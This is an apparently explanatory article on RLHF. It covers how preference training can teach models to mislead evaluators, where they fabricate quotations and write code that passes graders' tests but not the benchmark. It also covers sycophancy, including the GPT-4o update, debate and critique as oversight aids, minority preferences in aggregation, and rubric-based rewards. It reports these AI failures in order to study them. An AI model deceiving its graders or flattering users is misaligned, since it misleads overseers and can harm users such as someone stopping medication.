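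| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. For programs, approval and evaluators' errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. On the reading task, evaluators did worse than a coin flip after the model was trained with the task-specific reward.

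Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Most evaluators' error rates rose, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

In the reading task, both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models' inventions were more convincing. One argument included a fabricated quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained models defended one answer throughout. The trained programming model wrote hard-to-follow code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied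 more on their tests, which the code often passed. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF can produce this effect, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often current systems mislead people. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for anyone to read properly in three minutes. The programming reward was weak by design, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants have. However, Wen and colleagues note that much crowdsourced feedback comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on it.

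Looking inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did not help either. One type of probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautions against concluding that the model has no internal sign of its errors, because the probe may have failed to transfer from one kind of model to the other.

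### Confident wording and agreement

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated the effect of tone. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers, who could use Google and Wikipedia, to mark factual errors in the answers. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Style of answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
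|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style that had the most. The sample was only about 300 answers across five styles, so the percentages are rough. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers missed about nine in ten of the errors in authoritative answers, and that gap is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

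A separate group gave each answer an overall mark, and more assertive answers scored higher (a correlation of 0.68). In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall mark much more than a factual error did. A reward model trained on such marks would favour assertiveness and only weakly favour accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good, but those models differed in other ways too. InstructGPT's excessive hedging, described earlier, probably arose because its graders were told to reward humility. In both cases graders responded to tone because it is much easier to assess than truth.

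Graders can also easily reward an assistant for agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27% (for Llama 2).

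To test whether people's preferences encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

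Training can magnify this small effect. A 56% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution given earlier multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(2.4), or about 11. If nothing else in the reward counted against agreeing, a model that agreed with users' mistakes half the time before training would agree with them 92% of the time afterwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification formally and derives a correction that penalises unwarranted agreement.

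The reward also favors truthfulness, and Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing for it had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and during training it increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced some forms of sycophancy.

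The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and paired persuasive answers endorsing each one with answers correcting it. Claude 2's reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more of their judgements would not fully solve the problem.

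In a more recent study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained, but present in every version with later training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes demonstrations as well as preferences, so the result does not show that preferences alone are responsible.

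Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that studies in this field do not measure how people perceive the answers, and that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour. A model that reconsiders after an objection may be behaving sensibly, because users are often right. This criticism is weaker when the model drops a correct answer regardless of how confident it was.

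### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. A change in reward signals had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Users shared examples of its extravagant praise, including one in which it congratulated somebody for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

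OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what had changed in training. The company combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the use of memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the button data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

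This is the company's early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed one signal at a time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training, because asking people whether they are pleased will not reveal that a model has learned to please them in the moment. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results from users.

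### Helping the grader

The main response to these findings is to give graders help, such as critiques, usually from other models. A grader who would never find a bug in 500 lines of code may quickly confirm it once someone points to line 212. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to write such critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those written by humans in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead graders in a new way. People working with the model made fewer false reports than the model alone.

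Decomposition splits a task into parts that a person can check separately. To grade a summary of a long book, for example, a person can compare each chapter's summary with the chapter, and then the final summary with the chapter summaries. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) trained a model to break programs into pieces that people found easy to understand and repair. With this help, non-experts solved a third more problems and worked about three times as fast. Decomposition is less useful when the error lies in how the parts fit together.

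In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the hope is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on the same collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters could see the passage and the judges could not. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate, and weaker models reached 76% as judges, compared with 48%.

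Making Khan and colleagues' debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who heard only one side, became less accurate as the model became more persuasive. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the debaters could use quotations that a program had verified against the passage, which removed one of the tricks that worked best on the evaluators.

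Debate has also helped somewhat when people start with strong opinions about the facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a conversation with a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5% for sceptics, whose prior beliefs were furthest from the evidence.

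Debate has less of an advantage when the judge lacks skill rather than information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading tasks with a hidden passage but gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could already see everything. A verified quotation can show a judge what a passage contains, but not whether a proof is valid if the judge can't follow it.

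Debate can also fail if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. An argument with a hundred plausible steps may have one bad step that neither debater can find, and simply insisting that an error exists is not persuasive. Wen and colleagues add that most research on assisted grading has not tested its methods on the kind of subtle, misleading errors that RLHF produced in their experiment.

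### Whether checking is easier than producing

Assisted grading depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. This often seems true in everyday life, where people can judge a meal, a translation into their own language or a repaired boiler without being able to do the work themselves. But there are clear exceptions. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, yet it is extremely hard, as far as anyone knows, to confirm from the result alone that it is the product of exactly two primes.

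Optimists reply that the producer can hand over the two primes, which makes the check easy again. More generally, a grader can insist on evidence and send back anything that remains unclear. The grader only needs to be able to recognise some good answers, not judge every possible one.

Sceptics answer that confirming one flaw is much easier than establishing that there are none. A reviewer can verify a reported security hole in minutes, but fixing each reported hole doesn't show that the program is safe. They also doubt that experience is a fair guide, because people mostly delegate work they can check and rarely notice the errors that fooled them. Training makes this worse because it searches for answers that pass review.

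Rejecting answers and asking again helps less than it seems to if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and a grader approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If the grader keeps asking until an answer passes, the accepted answer will be right 43% of the time, up from 20%. But if training makes wrong answers convincing enough that half of them pass, the figure drops to 31%.

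The sceptics are right that checking is not easier in general, and the optimists are right that developers can choose what kind of answer to ask for. Websites similarly have visitors format comments with a few simple symbols instead of raw HTML, because harmful HTML is hard to spot. This works well for comments, but requiring a legal opinion or medical judgement to use reasoning that a non-expert can follow means rejecting some correct answers whose justification takes years of training to understand.

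## What human ratings record when people disagree about values

Helping graders check answers reduces their mistakes but not their differences in values. Collecting more votes also affects these two causes of disagreement very differently.

If 11 graders each have a 70% chance of picking the factually correct answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least six graders make the same mistake. Stiennon and colleagues found a smaller gain when their graders compared summaries. A single grader agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. The majority would have reached 81% if the researchers had always been right and the graders' mistakes had been independent, but the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. They agreed about 95% of the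 time on comparisons they had discussed, so much of their disagreement probably came from details that one of them had missed, although people who talk things over also tend to give way to each other.

Adding graders doesn't cancel out mistakes that they share. If a false answer is so well written that each grader has only a 40% chance of rejecting it, a majority of 11 graders will reject it about 25% of the time, and a larger group will reject it even less often.

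Suppose one answer recommends closing the high street to cars, the other recommends against it, and 60% of the town favours closing it. Eleven residents picked at random will give a majority for closure about 75% of the time, and 101 residents will do so about 98% of the time. More votes give a more reliable measure of local opinion, but they do not show that the other 40% are wrong. On a question like this, the majority view also depends on whom the developers ask, since a panel of 101 shopkeepers might vote just as firmly against closure.

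A split vote does not show whether the raters hold different values or one of them made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines labels that separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and argues that taking the majority label presents a value judgement as a fact. It also concedes that a 2–1 split could mean one person misread the post.

### How training can turn 60/40 into 98/2

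With a 60/40 split over the high street, the best-fitting gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the exact solution described earlier gives the majority's answer this probability:

P(majority's answer) = 1.5^(1/β) / (1 + 1.5^(1/β))

The same calculation works for other splits:

| β | 51/49 split | 60/40 split | 80/20 split |
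|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the model takes each side as often as the graders did, but with β = 0.1 it takes the majority's side 98% of the time, even though the reward model is the same. The reward gap of 0.405 still reflects the 40% who disagreed, and the next stage of training removes most of that disagreement. Developers usually choose β for other reasons, so they may not have considered that it also determines how much of a minority view survives.

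Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for cases in which training all but eliminates a minority view. They show that with no penalty (β = 0), a 51/49 split is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. But most of their analysis concerns the starting model, which can distort the result even at β = 1, where the trained model's odds are the graders' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds. Suppose 60% of graders prefer an answer that the starting model gives only 1% of the time. The trained model will give it about 1.5% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the figure to 37%. No fixed β reliably reproduces the graders' split, because a small β exaggerates their majority and a large one keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

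In experiments with two open models, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers and found that the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model split it more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Their measure may overstate this imbalance, because it compares two exact wordings and the same view can be worded in thousands of ways.

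Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that an ideally trained model's answers would split the same way as the graders' preferences. When they applied it directly, the smaller model's output did not read like human text. Almost every possible string of tokens is meaningless, and the reward model may not score such strings sensibly. They solved this by giving the bonus only for answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for one model and 41% for the other.

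Whether a model's answers should match the split among graders depends on why the graders disagreed. If 40% of them preferred an answer with a false claim about a medicine, a perfectly matched model would repeat the claim 40% of the time. In the high street example, a matched model would tell six users in ten that the street should be closed and the other four that it shouldn't, and none of them would hear both sides. An answer that sets out the whole dispute might suit more people, but training will favour it only if the reward model scores it highly.

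### What graders disagree about

The contractors who graded answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. A separate, unscreened group, whose choices were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. A rate of about 73% could mean that every comparison splits people 84 to 16, or that people are unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues could not easily tell which, because most of the comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor.

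For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained individual graders' votes for two datasets that had previously been published only with the votes combined. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four graders each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five graders scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Most of the prompts came from real users. The researchers counted a pair as divided if graders disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

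They then read samples of the divided pairs to work out the causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
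| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

In one example, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and people who want a quick suggestion will choose differently from people who want to think it through. In another, the user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer was that there are none, while the other included some. This is much closer to a moral disagreement, but such cases are a minority in both datasets. The study gives good evidence that most split votes are not mistakes, but much less evidence that they reflect deep differences in values, because most of them concern length, layout or what the user meant.

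Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether reward models reflect these divisions. A reward model that learned from every vote and generalised perfectly would give a 95/5 case a reward gap of about 2.9 and a 60/40 case a gap of 0.405. The models they trained showed little or no such difference. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning when graders agreed, 80% when they were divided, and 82% when graders on both sides had strong preferences. Training on every individual vote lowered these averages to 67%, 66% and 69%, but still did not separate the cases. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels averaged 75% when graders agreed and 72% when they were divided. The test sets were small, with between 69 and 298 pairs in each of these groups.

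The researchers then ranked pairs by the size of the gap to see whether small gaps pointed to disagreement. Reward models with a single score ranked a divided pair ahead of an agreed one between 40% and 49% of the time, while guessing would do so 50% of the time. The formula allows a smaller gap for a divided case, but these models could not predict which new cases would divide people. The minority's votes can therefore be lost before β has any effect.

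*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts and found that reward models followed the average rating less closely when people disagreed. Some of this drop is expected, because strong disagreement tends to put the average near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation among the averages for any model to predict.

### One reward for a mixed population

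The Bradley–Terry model has a reasonable interpretation when people disagree by mistake. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the model from one set of assumptions. Each answer has a single true value, each grader sees that value with some personal bias, and the difference between a grader's biases on two answers varies randomly according to a fixed distribution. These assumptions suit graders who are all trying to estimate the same quantity, but under them a shopkeeper's vote against closing the high street counts as an error in measuring how good closure is.

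Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitted reward means when graders differ systematically. They proved that it ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. Here an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer:

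Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to B) over the other answers B

Suppose 100 graders rank three answers about closing the high street. Sixty rank full closure first, weekend closure second and no change last. The other forty rank weekend closure first, no change second and full closure last.

| Answer | Beats full closure | Beats weekend closure | Beats no change | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
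| Full closure | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Weekend closure | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No change | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Weekend closure gets the highest reward, even though 60% of graders prefer full closure. If developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, weekend closure scores about 0.31 higher than full closure. That gap predicts that 58% of people prefer weekend closure to full closure, when only 40% do. Without the answer recommending no change, full closure would have won 60/40. The result depends on which other answers were available as well as on what people think of the top two.

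Graders can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty pretend to like weekend closure least, its Borda count falls to 40% and full closure wins with 60%. Paid contractors have little reason to do this and rarely know how others will vote. An organised group of users pressing a chatbot's thumbs-down button might have both a reason to misreport and enough votes to change the result.

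The Borda count helped a compromise in this example, so it does not always override minorities. But it can fail them badly when they care much more than the majority, because a comparison does not record how strongly someone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information leaves the 80% of users who don't need it worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10 units each. Users gain 1.2 units on average, but the information loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out.

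More comparisons would not fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when graders differ in ways the data do not record. They also found that the reward fitted by the usual method ranks answers by their average benefit if people's differences amount to independent noise of the same kind for every answer. Random mistakes can fit this description, but a division between rich and poor students over grant information does not.

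The theorem assumes that graders make unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and that the reward model can fit any set of scores. In practice, graders usually compare a given pair only once and a neural network estimates the rest, so real reward models only roughly follow the Borda count.

### Who the graders are

InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. Most of the prompts came from customers, whom the company had at first drawn from a waiting list that began with its own employees. To test whether the results depended on particular contractors, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings from four-fifths of them and used the models to predict the preferences of the rest. Accuracy was 72.4%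 for the contractors used in training and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for the others. The models had evidently learned preferences that the contractors shared, but the contractors were a small group who had all passed the same screening test, which included how often they agreed with the researchers.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers encouraged them to raise controversial subjects and matters they cared about. Even this sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

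Model rankings changed depending on who gave the ratings. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. Participants also chose their own topics, so groups were partly rating answers to different questions. But when people from different backgrounds asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, they still preferred different answers.

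Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that served women and non-binary people less well than the models representative panels chose. In the US sample, panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels, but left non-white participants worse off. When people saw the most popular model alongside three others, they picked it only 45% of the time, so whichever model a panel chose, most people would have preferred another.

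*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and varied both the mix of raters and the way researchers processed their ratings. Both changes affected how the trained models behaved.

In a newer study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some answers to express secular or traditional values, and others to emphasise personal freedom or security. Opinions varied widely within every country, so nationality is a poor guide to which answer a person will prefer.

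The same researchers gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, a position shared by only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model independently wrote four answers to a prompt, usually none of them was traditional or emphasised security. A grader with traditional views who sees four secular answers can only pick the least bad one, so recruiting more such graders would add very little to the data.

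To solve this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". Traditional answers then appeared in 60% of sets, up from 15%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people compared answers to the same prompt, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

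*Artificial Hivemind* also reports that different models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) counter that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after they account for this. They too found that changing the prompt reliably makes a model's answers more varied.

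### Four remedies and the choices they leave

**Predicting a distribution.** A reward model can predict the spread of people's scores instead of a single number. In *Diverging Preferences*, models of this kind chose the preferred answer about as accurately as ordinary reward models and were better at spotting disagreement. Given one pair of answers that divided raters and one that didn't, the best model ranked the divided pair as more contested 65% of the time, which is an improvement but would still miss many disputes.

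How the ratings are distributed also matters. If half the graders give an answer 1 out of 5 and half give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had given it 3. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that ratings often form separate clusters, and presents a model whose predicted distribution of ratings can have several peaks.

However, pairwise votes do not fully determine the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every average and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per answer solve this, one for whether the answer meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. In their experiments, these labels came from other reward models and model judges, so they reflected those models' standards of quality.

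Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what developers can do with a predicted spread. They used a dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, and did not tell the reward model which was which. Then they tried jailbreaks, prompts that people have worded to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One that predicted a spread did worse when they used its average score, at 32%. When they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted spread, the figure fell to 13%, and the model still judged helpfulness about as well as before. The improvement came from the cautious scoring rule. (The experiment also mixed two sets of instructions, which is a cleaner division than most disagreements between people.)

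A developer whose model predicts the spread of ratings must still choose which part of it to reward. Using the average lets a large group outweigh a small one, while using the bottom 1% of ratings gives a small group that hates an answer nearly a veto. Predicting the spread also doesn't make the model equally accurate for everyone. In a study of how severe people judge cyberbullying to be, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that predicting the spread improved the match with both men's and women's judgements but left the gap in accuracy between the two groups the same size.

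Developers can model graders separately by fitting a different reward for each person or group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for doing this with individuals, partly because averaging contradictory votes can create false patterns that a model then exploits. The main obstacle is the small amount of data from each person. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Even if every comparison tested the same preference, such as traditional against secular answers, an estimate of how often a person takes one side could be off by about 12 percentage points with 67 votes and by more than 20 with 19. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that researchers had mostly tested earlier methods on simulated disagreements, which are probably tidier than real ones.

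Grouping people provides more data for each reward, but someone has to choose the groups. A label that hides most of the variation is a poor choice, as nationality would have been in the five-country survey. Separate rewards also do not determine which answer to give when everyone must receive the same one, as on a public information page.

A developer can maximise the reward of whichever group does worst, instead of the average reward. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, which takes this approach, among several methods for diverse preferences. MaxMin-RLHF would keep the Pell Grant information, since leaving it out hurts low-income students far more than including it bothers anyone else.

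It can also give a very small group complete control. Suppose 98% of users value one answer at 10 and the other 2% value it at 1, while everybody values a second answer at 2. The rule picks the second answer, although almost everyone loses 8 and the small group gains only 1. Ouyang and colleagues suggest the less drastic option of giving extra weight to graders from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

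Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so the votes alone cannot show which group is worst off. The developer has to decide which groups count and how to put their rewards on a common scale. PRISM's numerical ratings help a little, but two people who like a response equally may still score it differently, one giving it 70 out of 100 and the other 50.

**Letting users steer.** A model can adapt to what each user asks for, which avoids having to find one answer for everyone. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how well models learn to favour a given set of values, using four methods that ranged from showing the model ten examples to training it with reinforcement learning. All four failed when the answers the models learned from were written independently, even when those answers came from 21 different models. With sets of deliberately varied answers, the versions given further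 training beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o simulated the graders and also judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a consistent preference from suitable data, but not how satisfied real users would be.

Even when users can steer a model, the developer must still choose how it behaves for people who never change the settings, and which requests it should refuse. Some of PRISM's participants wanted models that would argue against "woke" views, while others wanted neutrality. One user's preferences may also affect other people, for instance when that user asks for help with a political leaflet.

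The developer also has to decide which parts of an answer users can influence. Two people with different priorities can reasonably get different recommendations on the minimum wage, but both should get the same estimate of how many jobs would be lost if it rose. A model trained on their preferences between complete answers may learn to adjust the estimate to the user as well.

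## Rubrics, model judges and later outcomes as substitutes for an answer key

Developers can stop a user's priorities from changing the estimate of job losses by grading the estimate separately from the rest of the answer. A rubric allows this by dividing a good answer into written criteria. A model judge, a language model acting as the grader, then decides which criteria an answer meets. Rubrics are one of several substitutes for an answer key that developers use to extend reinforcement learning to work that no simple program can mark, such as medical advice, summaries and fiction. Developers can also apply most of these substitutes to a contested question, such as whether to close a high street to cars, but the substitutes differ in whose view the model learns.

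### Rubrics scored by a model judge

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every prompt its own rubric. Criterion j has a weight w_j, and the judge records c_j = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r = (w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k)

With a single criterion, that the final answer matches the key, this is the same as RLVR.

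Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and each rubric had 7.5 criteria on average. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer was to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. In training, the researchers weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and those for avoiding a pitfall at 0.9.

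Suppose answer A calculates 780 mEq from the patient's figures, calls his condition severe and recommends giving all of it within four hours. Answer B omits the calculation, recommends about 150 mEq and explains that a full correction would be too fast to be safe.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A, strict judge | A, lenient judge | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
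| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the working, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 5.3 | **0.32** | **0.51** | **0.49** |

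The lenient judge gives full credit when an answer meets only half of a two-part criterion, which is enough to rank answer A above answer B, even though A gives five times the recommended dose.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

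| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

For the three rubric results, the judge read the criteria and then gave a single mark out of ten, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics did no harm (the score went from 37.2% to 38.8% in a separate comparison), and removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged. The researchers suspect that models are bad at writing useful pitfalls, which requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

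HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also scores answers with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluations, so part of the gain may come from a better fit to how that judge scores answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the best rubric method did a relative 7% better than using the judge's overall mark, compared with up to 31% better on HealthBench.

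A rubric for the high street question might give 1.0 for accurate figures on traffic and sales, 0.7 for the residents' case, 0.7 for the shopkeepers' case and 0.9 for fair wording. An answer that does all of this earns full marks whatever it recommends, or if it recommends nothing. Suppose the person writing the rubric adds 1.0 for recommending closure. The balanced answer with no recommendation drops to 3.3/4.3, or 0.77, while an answer that recommends closure and leaves out the shopkeepers gets 3.6/4.3, or 0.84. The model will learn to recommend closure because the person who wrote the rubric favours it. Anyone who reads the rubric can see this bias, whereas a reward model's bias is hard to see because it is encoded in its parameters.

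### How reliable the judges are

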